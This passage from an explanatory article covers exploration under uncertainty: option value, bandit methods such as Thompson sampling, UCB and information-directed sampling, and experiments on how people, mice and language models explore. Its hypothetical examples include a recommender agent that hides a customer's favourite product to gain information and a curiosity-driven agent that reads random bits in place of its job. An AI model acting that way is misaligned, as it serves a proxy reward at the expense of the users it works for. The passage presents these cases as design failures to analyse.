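The left side is the expected loss that waiting avoids, here 4. The right side is what the agent gives up by getting the gain late, here 0.9. For the deletion agent with p = 0.0005, waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.5, so the agent should wait for conclusive information about the server unless the delay would destroy about half the value of the job.

Irreversibility matters because it prevents the agent from acting now and correcting a mistake later. If the agent could undo the act after learning the truth, a mistake might lose a total of 2 instead of 40. Acting now would then be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8, which would make it better than waiting.

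Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this idea for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Claude Henry made a similar argument that year. Economists call the extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates it to the work of Dixit and Pindyck, who found a similar reason for firms to postpone irreversible investments.

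The term differs from the value of information in the whole decision, as Hanemann (1989) shows in *Information and the concept of option value*, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent that waited without expecting to learn anything would value waiting at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the prospect of learning adds 3.6 to the value of waiting. But an agent with no prospect of learning would act at once for 5, so the prospect of learning improves the whole decision by only 3.1.

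Waiting can also be irreversible. A government that delays cutting pollution avoids spending money it can't get back, but the pollution may do permanent damage in the meantime. Suppose that waiting in the example also carried a one-in-ten chance of a separate loss of 40, which acting now would prevent. Waiting would then be worth 8.1 − 4 = 4.1, and the agent should act. The case for delay is therefore strongest when the fallback is safe for as long as the agent expects to wait.

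The source of the information also matters. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. That is reasonable for research that others are doing anyway, but often nobody learns how an action turns out until someone takes it. In that case the agent learns nothing by waiting, and the expected value falls from 5 to 4.5. The agent would do better to act now, or to try the action first on a scale where failure would be tolerable.

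## Choosing between directed and random exploration

Trying an action on a tolerable scale makes most sense when the agent will face the same choice again, because it can then use what it learns. The choice is then a bandit problem, in which the agent must decide how much reward to give up now to find out which option is best. In an ordinary bandit problem the agent can recover from any mistake, so it can safely learn by trial and error. It can explore randomly, by adding chance to its choice, or in a directed way, by picking an option for what it expects to learn from it.

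Suppose a software agent compresses log files every hour with one of three tools. A successful run earns 1, and a failed run earns 0 and does no damage. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, use a record that fits this case:

| Tool | Runs | Successes | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 |
| B | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0.43 |

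The agent began by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so its estimate for C is 3/7 rather than 2/5. A greedy agent uses tool A and will probably keep using it forever. Tool C might well be worth another run, since there is an 18% chance that it is the best of the three, but tool B isn't, because it is almost certainly worse than A.

### Adding chance

The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the agent uses the tool with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it picks a tool at random. If ε is 0.1, it uses A about 93% of the time, and B and C about 3% each. B gets as many trials as C, although the agent has almost nothing left to learn about B.

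With a constant ε, the agent also keeps losing reward after it has learned everything it needs. If C's true success rate is 0.4, this agent loses about 0.013 per run, or 133 over 10,000 runs. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a schedule that avoids this. With K options, the agent sets ε to K/(d²t) in round t, where d is smaller than the gap between the best option and the next best. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For the three tools, ε would be about 75/t, which is 7.5% after 1,000 rounds and 0.75% after 10,000. But the agent needs to know roughly how large the gap is before it has found the best tool.

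Softmax makes the chance depend on the estimates. It picks option a with probability

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

where Q is the estimated reward, the sum runs over all options b, and τ is a "temperature" that sets how random the choice is. With τ = 0.1, the agent uses A 76% of the time, B 10% and C 14%. Bad options get fewer trials than mediocre ones, which is an improvement if some of the options are very bad. But softmax ignores how much evidence lies behind each estimate. If C had the same estimate after a thousand runs, the agent would still pick it 14% of the time.

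### Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for clinical trials. The agent draws one success rate at random from its posterior for each tool, then uses the tool with the highest draw. The draws for A are close to 0.6 and those for B are close to 0.4, but the draws for C vary widely because the agent has seen only five runs of it. The agent therefore uses A with probability 0.82, C with probability 0.18, and B almost never. These are also the probabilities that each tool is the best, which is why *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also calls the method "probability matching".

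Thompson sampling combines random and directed exploration. The agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and takes the action that is best under that hypothesis, without working out what an action would teach it. But the posterior determines how widely the draws vary, so the agent explores options that might be best and gradually stops exploring as it gathers evidence.

An example with two options shows what it leaves out. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 11 from X and 10 from Y, and its beliefs about both averages are normal distributions with standard deviations σ_X and σ_Y. Thompson sampling picks X with probability

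Φ((11 − 10) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two variances add up to 8, the probability is 0.64. It makes no difference whether the uncertainty is all about X, all about Y or split between them. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, accordingly count Thompson sampling as random exploration, because its choices depend on total uncertainty. They count upper confidence bounds as directed, because there it matters which option is the uncertain one. Experiments can use this difference to tell the two kinds of exploration apart.

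An upper confidence bound, or UCB, is the highest average reward that an option could plausibly have, and the agent picks the option with the highest bound. In the last example, with a bonus of one standard deviation, it picks X if all the uncertainty is about X (13.8 against 10) and Y if it is all about Y (12.8 against 11). A standard version called UCB1 uses

observed average + √(2 ln t / N)

where N is the number of times the agent has tried the option. The bounds are 0.72 for A, 0.52 for B and 2.14 for C, so the agent uses C. No success rate can be 2.14, and the looseness is expensive. If C goes on succeeding 40% of the time, the agent will use it about 140 more times in a row before going back to A, losing about 28 successes. A tighter version, Bayes UCB, takes the bound from the posterior. It also picks C, but with a bound of about 0.92.

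### Computing what a pull would reveal

UCB rewards uncertainty without asking whether a pull would lead to a better choice. The knowledge gradient does ask. With n rounds left, it gives each option the score

expected reward + n × (expected best estimate after one pull − best estimate now)

and the agent picks the highest. One more success would raise the estimate for C to 4/8, which is still below A's 0.60. No single run can change which tool looks best, so the second term is zero and the agent uses A. The deletion agent made the same mistake when it looked only one step ahead and priced a single 50% check at nothing.

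The knowledge-gradient policy can keep choosing the worse action forever. In *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2017) give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each head and can toss either a fair coin or a second coin whose chance of heads is 3/4 or 1/4. Suppose the probability that the second coin is the good kind is 0.2. One head would raise its expected payoff from 0.35 to 0.46, still below the fair coin's 0.5. The agent therefore always tosses the fair coin and never learns which kind the second coin is. On average, it loses 0.05 per toss compared with always tossing the better coin. The policy does better when few trials remain. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) notes that it is optimal by definition when the agent can take exactly one more measurement before making a final choice.

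The Gittins index looks further ahead. It compares each option with a sure reward, and asks how large that reward would have to be before the agent stopped caring which it got. Suppose an arm pays 1 every time with probability 0.1 and otherwise never pays, and each round counts for 0.99 as much as the one before. An agent that tries the arm can switch to a sure reward of s per round if the first pull fails. It is indifferent when

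s = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99 × s

which gives an index of 0.92. The arm's expected reward is only 0.1. The difference is what *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) calls the learning bonus. It is so large here because one failed pull costs little, while a success would pay off for many rounds.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, show how the index can differ from looking one step ahead. An agent already has an open box containing 10 and may open two others at a cost of 1 each, but can keep the contents of only one box. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5; otherwise they are empty. Opening box 1 and then stopping would improve on the 10 by 1 on average, and opening box 2 by 0.6, so one-step lookahead starts with box 1. The Gittins index of each box is the sure reward at which opening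 it would just break even:

½ × (14 − G₁) = 1, so G₁ = 12

⅕ × (18 − G₂) = 1, so G₂ = 13

The agent should therefore open box 2 first. If it finds 18, it stops; otherwise, it opens box 1. This plan is worth 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for starting with box 1. In other examples, the loss from looking only one step ahead can be arbitrarily large.

Always taking the option with the highest index is optimal if the options are independent, only the chosen one changes, and the agent either discounts later rewards at a constant rate or stops once it has finished with one option. Few real problems meet these conditions. Scully and Terenin list several cases without this guarantee, including options whose rewards are correlated and boxes that the agent may take without opening. The deletion job is an example of the second, since the agent can run it without checking the server. The index can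 also be hard to compute, because it requires solving a separate stopping problem for every state of knowledge the agent might reach. Scully and Terenin argue that the index is often a good guide even where following it isn't optimal.

### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy propose a method that keeps the idea of pricing information but doesn't require a pull to change the agent's mind at once. For any way π of choosing among the options, with some probability on each, they define the information ratio

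Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π)

Information-directed sampling (IDS) chooses π, the probabilities with which the agent picks each option, to minimize the ratio Δ(π)²/g(π). Δ is the regret the agent expects in this round, and g is the information gain, which is how much the agent expects the round to reduce its uncertainty about which option is best, measured by entropy. IDS never needs to randomize between more than two options.

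For the two coins, the expected regret is 0.05 for the fair coin and 0.20 for the second, and only the second gives any information. The ratio is lowest when the agent tosses the second coin with probability one third. The agent needs some randomness here because, if it follows a fixed rule and picks the fair coin today, it learns nothing and will pick the same coin tomorrow. IDS therefore also chooses at random, but only after computing what each option would reveal.

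All seven methods can be compared on the three tools:

| Method | Choice | What drives exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | A 93%, B 3%, C 3% | Chance alone |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | A 76%, B 10%, C 14% | Chance, weighted by estimated reward |
| Thompson sampling | A 82%, C 18% | Chance, weighted by the probability of being best |
| UCB1 | C | Uncertainty about each option's own reward |
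| Knowledge gradient | A | Computed effect of one pull on the best estimate |
| Gittins index | C if later rewards count for enough, otherwise A | Computed value of an option the agent can drop at any time |
| IDS | A 90%, C 10% | Computed information about which option is best |

### The revealing arm

Russo and Van Roy designed another example to show how these methods differ. One of 100 arms always gives a reward of 1, and the other 99 always give 0. An additional arm gives 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the arm that gives 1. This additional arm never gives more than 0.5, but pulling it once identifies the arm that gives 1.

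Thompson sampling never pulls the revealing arm, because there is no value of θ for which that arm is the best. It tries the others one at a time and needs 50.5 pulls on average to find the one that pays. UCB has the same problem, since the revealing arm's upper bound is 0.5 and every untried arm's is 1. IDS compares the arms like this:

| | Expected regret | Information gain | Information ratio |
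|---|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary arm | 0.990 | 0.08 bits | 12.1 |
| The revealing arm | 0.974 | 6.64 bits | 0.14 |

It pulls the revealing arm once and the rewarding arm from then on. Its total regret is 0.97, compared with an average of 49.5 for Thompson sampling.

The example is easier than it looks, because the revealing arm also has the highest expected reward at the start, 0.026 against 0.01. A greedy agent would therefore pull it too, even though it ignores the value of the information. If the arm's expected reward were a tenth as large, the greedy agent would pass it over, but IDS and the knowledge gradient would still choose it. The knowledge gradient handles this problem well because a single pull removes all the uncertainty.

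Checking a server before deleting its files has the same structure. An agent that already knew whether the server was live would never check, so Thompson sampling and UCB would never choose to check. In the original deletion job, Thompson sampling would run the job unchecked 99.8% of the time, however large the possible loss, because 99.8% is the probability that running it is best.

The knowledge gradient does poorly when the agent has to combine the results of several tests. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, one of 128 components is valuable and the agent can test any group of them at once. A safe alternative always gives half the reward that the valuable component would. IDS tests half of the remaining candidates each time and finds the component in seven tests. The knowledge gradient tests components one at a time, because only a test of a single component could immediately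 reveal something better than the safe alternative, so it needs about 64 tests on average.

### What the regret bound guarantees

The information ratio also leads to a guarantee. If it is never above λ, then expected regret in any round is at most √(λg), so the agent can lose a lot only in rounds where it learns a lot. The total it can learn is limited by H, the entropy of its initial beliefs about which option is best. Regret over T rounds is greatest when the learning is spread evenly, which gives

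expected regret ≤ √(λHT)

For rewards between 0 and 1, λ is at most half the number of options. If ten options are equally likely to be best, the entropy H, computed with natural logarithms, is 2.3, and the bound on total loss is 107 over 1,000 rounds. Over 100,000 rounds it is 1,073, so the bound on average loss per round falls from 0.107 to 0.011. If every pull reveals the reward each option would have given, λ is at most 1/2 and the 1,000-round bound drops to 34.

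These limits are loose, and they don't show that IDS is better than Thompson sampling. Russo and Van Roy obtain them by bounding the ratio for Thompson sampling, which can't be lower than the ratio for IDS. The guarantee is also an average over the agent's prior, so it depends on that prior being reasonable.

A better test is to compare IDS with the best possible policy, which is feasible only in very small problems. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, December 2025) makes this comparison for two coins and two possible states of the world. In one case, the coins are biased by the same amount in opposite directions, and the agent doesn't know which is better. Tossing either coin is then equally informative, so IDS picks the one that looks better, which is optimal. Total regret stays finite even over unlimited rounds. If the better coin wins 55% of the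 time and the other 45%, an agent that starts with no idea which is which will, on average, win about 5 fewer tosses in total than if it had always picked the better coin.

In the other case, one coin is fair, as in the example where the knowledge gradient failed. IDS is too greedy here and stops tossing the uncertain coin too soon. With the earlier numbers and a discount factor of 0.99, the optimal agent would toss the uncertain coin every time as long as it had at least a 2.8% chance of being the good kind. Standard IDS tosses it only a third of the time even when that chance is 20%. Hirling and colleagues did better with a variant that in effect divides regret, rather than squared regret, by information. Its regret grew with the logarithm of the time horizon, which is the same order as the optimum. But the variant explored too much for some other pairs of coins, and they found no single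 setting that was best for every pair.

### Why random exploration is still common

These differences are often small in practice. Russo and Van Roy simulated 1,000 rounds with ten independent arms whose success rates were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1:

| Method | Average regret | Computing time per decision (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| IDS | 18.0 | 11,013 |
| Bayes UCB | 22.8 | 126 |
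| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 25 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 36 |
| UCB1 | 130.7 | 8 |

The best arm would earn about 909 on average, and choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 409. Thompson sampling gets within about 3% of the maximum. IDS gains only one more percentage point but takes over 400 times as long to compute, and more than 6,000 times as long with 70 arms. A hundredth of a second is negligible for an agent that compresses files every hour, but it matters for a website that picks advertisements for millions of visitors. The knowledge gradient's regret also varied widely between runs, from below 0.7 in the best tenth to above 159 in the worst tenth.

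Thompson sampling can also cope with a poor prior. Russo and colleagues simulated a system that recommends lists of items, most of which have only a few per cent chance of attracting a user. Thompson sampling's regret rose only from 71.5 with an accurate prior to 82.5 with a prior that made every attraction probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the poor prior was much too optimistic, which makes an agent explore more. A prior that was confidently too pessimistic could keep the agent from ever trying the best items.

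Epsilon-greedy is more robust to a wrong model. If the agent's model wrongly ruled out any success rate above 0.5 for tool C, Thompson sampling, the knowledge gradient and IDS would all stop using C. Epsilon-greedy would still try it in about one run in thirty, and the results would eventually show that the model was wrong. This protection exists only because epsilon-greedy eventually tries everything, which an agent must not do when a single try can be fatal. *Scalable and Interpretable Contextual Bandits* (2025) attributes the method's lasting appeal to its simplicity and low computing requirements.

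Sometimes an agent hardly needs to explore on purpose. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) compared methods for problems where the agent sees some information about each case before choosing. A method based on optimism performed best, with a simple greedy method close behind. The cases varied so much that the greedy agent tried different options anyway.

Making a new random draw at every step works badly when a reward is many steps away. Russo and colleagues describe a chain of states with a reward at one end, N steps to the left or right of the start. An agent that draws again at every step wanders back and forth, and needs at least 2^N attempts on average to reach an end, which is about a million for N = 20. An agent that makes one draw at the start of each attempt and sticks to it walks straight to one end, and learns on its first attempt where the reward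 is. Thompson sampling can solve this problem, but only if the agent keeps each random draw for long enough.

### Information for a decision and information for its own sake

How much exploration is worthwhile depends on who will use the results. Thompson had clinical trials in mind, but *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2013) reports that doctors have rarely used bandit designs. These designs give more of the trial's patients the better treatment, but can considerably reduce the trial's power to detect that it is better. That evidence matters mostly to patients outside the trial, whom the bandit's reward leaves out. A designer can fix this by including their outcomes in the reward, and the information still serves a decision, which is how to treat them.

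Other methods reward information whether or not any decision depends on it. Russo and Van Roy consider an agent that recommends products and whose reward includes a bonus for learning anything about the customer's tastes. The customer values a favourite product at 1, the second best at 1/2, the third at 1/3 and so on. The agent can show as many products as it likes, so it should always show all of them and let the customer choose. Suppose there are 100 products and the agent already knows the favourite. Showing everything earns 1 and reveals nothing new. Hiding the favourite earns only 1/2 but reveals the second choice, which provides ln 99, or about 4.6, units of information. If the agent values a unit of information at more than about 0.11, it will hide the favourite.

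IDS avoids this because it counts only information about which action is best, and here the agent knows that from the start. The entropy of the best action is zero, while the entropy of the customer's full ranking is 364. Russo and Van Roy prove a similar regret bound for a version of IDS that learns about everything, but that bound uses the larger entropy. They still consider this version useful because information about everything is sometimes much easier to compute.

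Curiosity bonuses in reinforcement learning carry a similar risk. A common kind rewards the agent for observations it failed to predict:

total reward = task reward + β × (prediction error)²

This helps when task rewards are too rare to guide the agent, because prediction errors draw it towards places it hasn't learned about. But some things are always unpredictable. Suppose the compression agent can open a log that shows a new random bit every time it looks. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. With β = 4, each look earns a bonus of 1, which is more than the 0.6 that the agent expects from running tool A. It will keep reading random bits instead of compressing files, however much experience it gets.

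Rewarding the agent for what it learns, and not for its surprise, removes part of the problem. Active inference, a theory of behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, scores a plan by two terms:

score = expected log-probability of the observations under the agent's preferences + expected information about hidden states

The second is the epistemic term. An agent that models the bits as pure noise expects to learn nothing from them, so they add nothing to the score. But if it models each new bit as a hidden fact about the world, it expects to gain one full bit of information every time it looks, no matter how many times it has looked before.

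The epistemic term can also favour facts that are learnable but useless. Finding out whether the server in the deletion job is live yields only 0.014 natural units of information, because the agent is already 99.8% sure. Finding out which of two equally likely data centres houses the server yields 0.69, nearly fifty times as much. Yet knowing whether the server is live is worth 0.998 to the agent, while knowing its location is worth nothing. The preference term can correct this if the agent plans far enough ahead to see that knowing the server's status will improve its next action, and if its preferences penalise wiping a live server heavily enough.

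IDS also has an advantage when some options are noisier than others. In *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues point out that UCB and Thompson sampling ignore these differences and may keep sampling noisy options. Their version of IDS measures the information from an option as ln(1 + σ²/ρ²), where σ² is the agent's uncertainty about the option's average reward and ρ² is the variance of a single observation. If σ² is 1, an option with a noise variance of 1 gives 0.69 units of information, while one with a variance of 100 gives only 0.01. The agent may therefore learn more from a less noisy option whose reward is related to the noisy one's, even if its reward is lower.

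Curiosity is easier to justify when the agent doesn't know what decisions it will face. An agent that will receive unknown jobs on a network next month has some reason to learn the layout now, including which data centre each server is in. It still has no reason to study random bits, since no future job could depend on them.

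## Testing which kind of exploration an agent uses

Anyone who can read an agent's code can see whether it calculates what it would learn from an action. With people, animals and large neural networks, researchers have to infer this from their subjects' choices. If the compression agent runs tool C, which has a lower estimate than tool A, it may be trying to learn about C, or it may have picked C by chance.

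Ordinary bandit problems rarely show which kind of exploration an agent uses. An agent learns more about good options because it picks them more often, so the options it knows least about are usually also the ones that look worst. Choosing one of those is consistent with either kind of exploration.

### The Horizon Task

In 2014 the psychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues published the Horizon Task, which breaks this link. Participants play a few hundred short games, each with two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. A machine's payouts vary around an average that stays fixed for the game, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Each game runs as follows:

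1. The screen shows whether the participant will get one free choice or six.
2. The computer dictates the first four plays. In some games the participant plays each machine twice, and in others plays one machine three times and the other once.
3. The participant chooses freely for the rest of the game.

The main analysis uses only the first free choice. At that point the experimenters have controlled what the participant knows, so the lesser-known machine is about as likely to look better as to look worse.

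In a game with six free choices, what a participant learns from the first can improve the other five, but in a game with only one, they can't use what they learn. The one-choice games therefore measure how often a participant picks an unfamiliar machine out of preference or a worse one through carelessness, and any increase in the six-choice games is evidence of exploration. Directed exploration is the increase in how often they pick the machine that has been played less. Random exploration is the increase in how often they pick the machine that has paid less when both have been played equally often, so that neither choice offers more information.

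Researchers also fit a curve to the choices. Ignoring any preference for the left or right machine, the probability of picking the lesser-known one is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(D + A)/σ))

where D is how much more that machine has paid on average, A is an information bonus in points, and σ is the noise in the decision. Suppose the lesser-known machine paid 52 and the other averaged 60, so D is −8. With no bonus and σ = 8, the participant picks the lesser-known machine 27% of the time. A bonus of 8 raises this to 50%, and doubling the noise instead raises it to 38%. The two are easiest to tell apart when both machines have paid the same, because noise then leaves the figure at 50% while a bonus of 8 raises it to 73%.

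Wilson and colleagues analysed the choices of 30 students. In the longer games, the students picked the lesser-known machine half the time even when it had paid 8 points less. The information bonus was larger in the longer games for 25 of the 30, and the noise was larger for 28. The average rise in the bonus was about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. The students used both kinds of exploration, but more of each than they should have. Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025) note in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* that the best policy has no noise, and a bonus of 0 in the short games and 3 points in the long ones.

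Directed exploration doesn't always show up so clearly. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, tested 82 students. The students chose the lower-paying machine 29% of the time in short games and 36% in long ones. Their choice of the lesser-known machine rose only from 51% to 55%, which could be chance (p = 0.08).

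The task also can't show whether people choose the lesser-known machine because it is more uncertain or because they can learn more from it. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026) separates the two and finds that people's choices followed uncertainty more closely than expected information gain. Simulated agents that followed uncertainty reproduced the results. They kept returning to whatever was hardest to learn about, which is closer to UCB than to information-directed sampling.

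### Relative and total uncertainty

Samuel Gershman's 2018 test varies the uncertainty of the options rather than the number of remaining choices. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020) describe and repeat it in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*. Participants choose repeatedly between two options, each labeled "safe" or "risky". A safe option gives the same reward every time, while a risky option's reward varies around a fixed average.

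| Comparison | What changes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Risky and safe, against safe and risky | Which option is uncertain | With directed exploration, choices shift towards the risky option |
| Two risky options, against two safe ones | Total uncertainty | With random exploration, choices follow the difference in reward less closely |

A regression then estimates how much each kind of uncertainty matters:

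P(choose option 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

V is the difference in expected reward. RU, the relative uncertainty, is σ₁ − σ₂, and TU, the total uncertainty, is √(σ₁² + σ₂²). In the earlier example of X and Y, moving all the uncertainty from X to Y changes RU from 2.8 to −2.8 but leaves TU at 2.8. An agent using only UCB would have w₃ = 0, and one using only Thompson sampling would have w₁ = w₂ = 0.

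In 31 people, Tomov and colleagues found that all three weights were above zero, and that a model with both kinds of exploration fitted better than a model with either alone. The shift towards the risky option was clear, but the direct comparison of two risky options with two safe ones gave much weaker evidence (p = 0.07). Binz and Endres reanalysed Gershman's data on 44 people and found three groups. Many participants looked like Thompson samplers, while others used a mixture.

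Gershman's test can't distinguish people who seek information from people who simply enjoy gambling, because both will prefer the risky option. The Horizon Task avoids this problem by including games with only one choice, where information has no later use. Researchers can subtract the preference for the uncertain option in those games from the preference in longer games.

### Evidence for two separate processes

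If directed and random exploration came from one process, changing one should usually change the other. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, used magnetic pulses to inhibit an area at the front of the brain in 25 people. Compared with pulses to a control site, this reduced directed exploration in the Horizon Task (p = 0.036), with the information bonus in the longer games falling by about 4.8 points. It had no detectable effect on random exploration.

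Part of that fall could have another cause, because someone who expects high payouts from the start will estimate a poorly known machine higher than a well-known one with the same average payout. For example, a participant who gives a prior guess of 50 the weight of one play would estimate 45 for a machine that paid 40 once, but 42.5 for a machine that paid 40 three times. This difference looks just like an information bonus. Subtracting the short games should remove it, which leaves a fall of about 3.1 points, with a 94% probability that there was any fall. This is suggestive, but 25 people are too few to rule out a modest effect on random exploration.

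*The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (Warren, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) found the reverse pattern. Warren and colleagues gave 22 people both a placebo and atomoxetine, a drug that raises levels of the brain chemical norepinephrine, without participants or experimenters knowing which was which. The drug reduced random exploration, which they had predicted it would increase, and didn't change directed exploration. When the options had been played equally often, the noise in people's choices grew from 4.2 in games with one free choice to 9.6 in games with eleven on placebo, but only from 4.4 to 7.1 on the drug. An earlier experiment with a similar drug had found no effect on exploration, so this one needs repeating.

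Brain imaging gives similar evidence. Tomov and colleagues found that activity in roughly the region that Zajkowski and colleagues had inhibited tracked relative uncertainty, while activity in a different part of the prefrontal cortex tracked total uncertainty. But they tested regions chosen from previous work, and the relative uncertainty result was not significant after correction when they searched the whole brain.

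Sadeghiyeh and colleagues tested whether exploration is linked to patience. They asked 82 students 27 questions, such as whether they would prefer $11 today or $30 in a week. The benefits of exploration come later, so people who care less about the future should seek less information. Students who discounted the future more showed less directed exploration, and discounting was not linked to random exploration. However, the link with directed exploration came mainly from the one-choice games, where the impatient students were more willing to pick the lesser-known machine, which left less room for an increase in the longer games. The result is therefore evidence that the two measures differ, but it gives little support to the theory that predicted the link.

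### How random is random exploration?

"Noise" in these models means any variation in choices that the model doesn't account for. For example, if a participant always favours the machine with the highest single payout and the model leaves this preference out, its effects will count as noise.

*Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) tested for this by secretly repeating games several minutes later, with the same four plays and the same payouts. If participants were following hidden rules based on those payouts, they would make the same choice both times. If the variation were pure chance, someone who picked the lower-paying machine 30% of the time would choose differently in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the pairs of games.

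The 65 participants fell between these extremes. Wang and Wilson estimate that about 14% of the variability was a fixed response to what was on the screen (95% interval: 5% to 29%). The other 86% is an upper limit on true randomness, because it includes influences such as where a person happened to be looking. The 14% may also be too low, because their method underestimated the fixed part by about a third in simulations.

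Both parts grew by about the same proportion in the longer games. If an agent explored by adding pure chance to its choices, only the random part would grow. A simpler explanation is that people give the payouts less weight when they have more choices left, which makes every other influence count for more.

Choices alone can't show why an agent explores more randomly. Phelps and colleagues point out that more noise, a weaker reward signal and a willingness to decide on less evidence all produce the same pattern of choices. Response times help to identify the last of these. Phelps and colleagues studied 298 younger and older adults and found that the older group explored less randomly in the longer games, apparently because they waited for more evidence before deciding.

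### Measuring one person's exploration

Researchers designed these tests to compare conditions across a group, and the tests are much less dependable for classifying an individual. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, had 175 people complete three bandit tasks twice, six weeks apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency between the two sessions, the Horizon Task's measure of directed exploration scored 0.30 and its measure of random exploration scored 0.11. Measures from the other two tasks scored about 0.5. A count of how often people switched options was more consistent than any of these measures, scoring 0.56 to 0.69.

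Scores on different tasks also agreed poorly. Directed exploration in the Horizon Task had correlations of only 0.12 and 0.17 with directed exploration in the other two tasks. This is partly because the score subtracts one noisy score from another, which makes the result noisier. But when Witte and colleagues used only the longer games, participants showed hardly any preference for the lesser-known machine. They had avoided it in the short games and avoided it less in the long ones, which is quite different from seeking information.

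Participants may also have had little reason to seek information, because with the payouts in this experiment, trying the lesser-known machine in a long game never changed which machine looked better. Witte and colleagues also used fewer games than the original task and hid past payouts, which may have lowered the scores. Still, their results are a reason for caution about links between exploration and personality. They found no significant link between exploration and anxiety, whereas Fan, Gershman and Phelps found one across two studies with 985 people, reported in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration and underestimation of uncertainty*.

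### Neural networks and language models

Binz and Endres also trained neural networks on Gershman's two-option problems, with varying limits on the networks' complexity. The networks learned only to earn reward, with no bonus for information, and always took the option they valued most. Yet the regression produced a range of exploration patterns like those of the human participants. A positive weight on relative uncertainty therefore shows that an agent favours uncertain options, but not that it has learning as a goal, since the preference may just be a habit that earned reward in training.

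The same caution applies to a language model, although some of the tests are easier to run on one. A tester can turn off the random sampling of the model's words and start it afresh with the same four payouts a thousand times, whereas a person would notice the repetition. If the model's choices still followed the payouts less closely in longer games, random sampling couldn't be the reason. The tester still needs one-choice games, in which the model can't use what it learns. If it tries the lesser-known machine just as often in these as in longer games, it isn't exploring for the sake of later choices. The tester should also change the story and the numbers, since the model may have read about the Horizon Task and be imitating its participants.

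### Exploring under threat

In most of these experiments, people lose only a few points for a bad choice. When an unfamiliar option could be dangerous, they have a reason to avoid it as well as a reason to try it. *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* (Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts, 2012) proposes that these motives compete, which would explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people seek uncertainty. If so, a measured information bonus is the net effect of both motives. A bonus of zero could mean that someone is indifferent, or that curiosity worth 5 points and fear worth 5 points cancel out.

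The effect of a threat on exploration may depend on whether the agent can gather information safely. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* describes a common experiment in which people sample two options as many times as they like, without consequences, before making one draw that counts. This sampling is like checking a server before deleting anything, and it makes sense to do more of it when the final draw could bring a loss.

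People behave differently when the only way to learn about an option is to try it. In Schulz, Wu and colleagues (2018), *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments*, 61 people searched for rewards among 21 positions on a line, where neighbouring positions gave similar rewards. Any reward below a threshold ended the round, so participants could earn nothing more in it. Other things equal, participants' odds of choosing a position were about 2.3 times as high if the evidence showed it was very probably safe, and about a third lower if trying it could reveal that other positions were safe too. Participants mostly passed up information that would have let them search more widely, and a model that maximised only the probability of staying safe predicted their choices best.

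In a second experiment, 62 people played some rounds with the threshold and some without. They scored lower without it, apparently because they searched more widely when nothing could end the round. Caution therefore did not lower their scores in this task. But the bonus was at most a dollar in total, and every round started afresh, so participants could learn from a mistake that ended a round. Participants in the first experiment also behaved much the same whether 55% or 80% of the positions were unsafe, so it is unclear whether they were responding to the size of the risk or only to the existence of a threshold.

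Even clear avoidance isn't enough to identify its cause. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) models the behaviour of 26 mice that found a harmless new object in a familiar space. Twelve soon became bold and later lost interest, five became bold and stayed interested, and nine continued to approach cautiously throughout. In the model, timid mice kept their visits so short that they learned little about whether the object was safe. A mouse could be timid because it thought a predator was likely or because it gave extra weight to the worst outcomes, as CVaR does. Shen and Dayan couldn't distinguish between these explanations using the behaviour alone.

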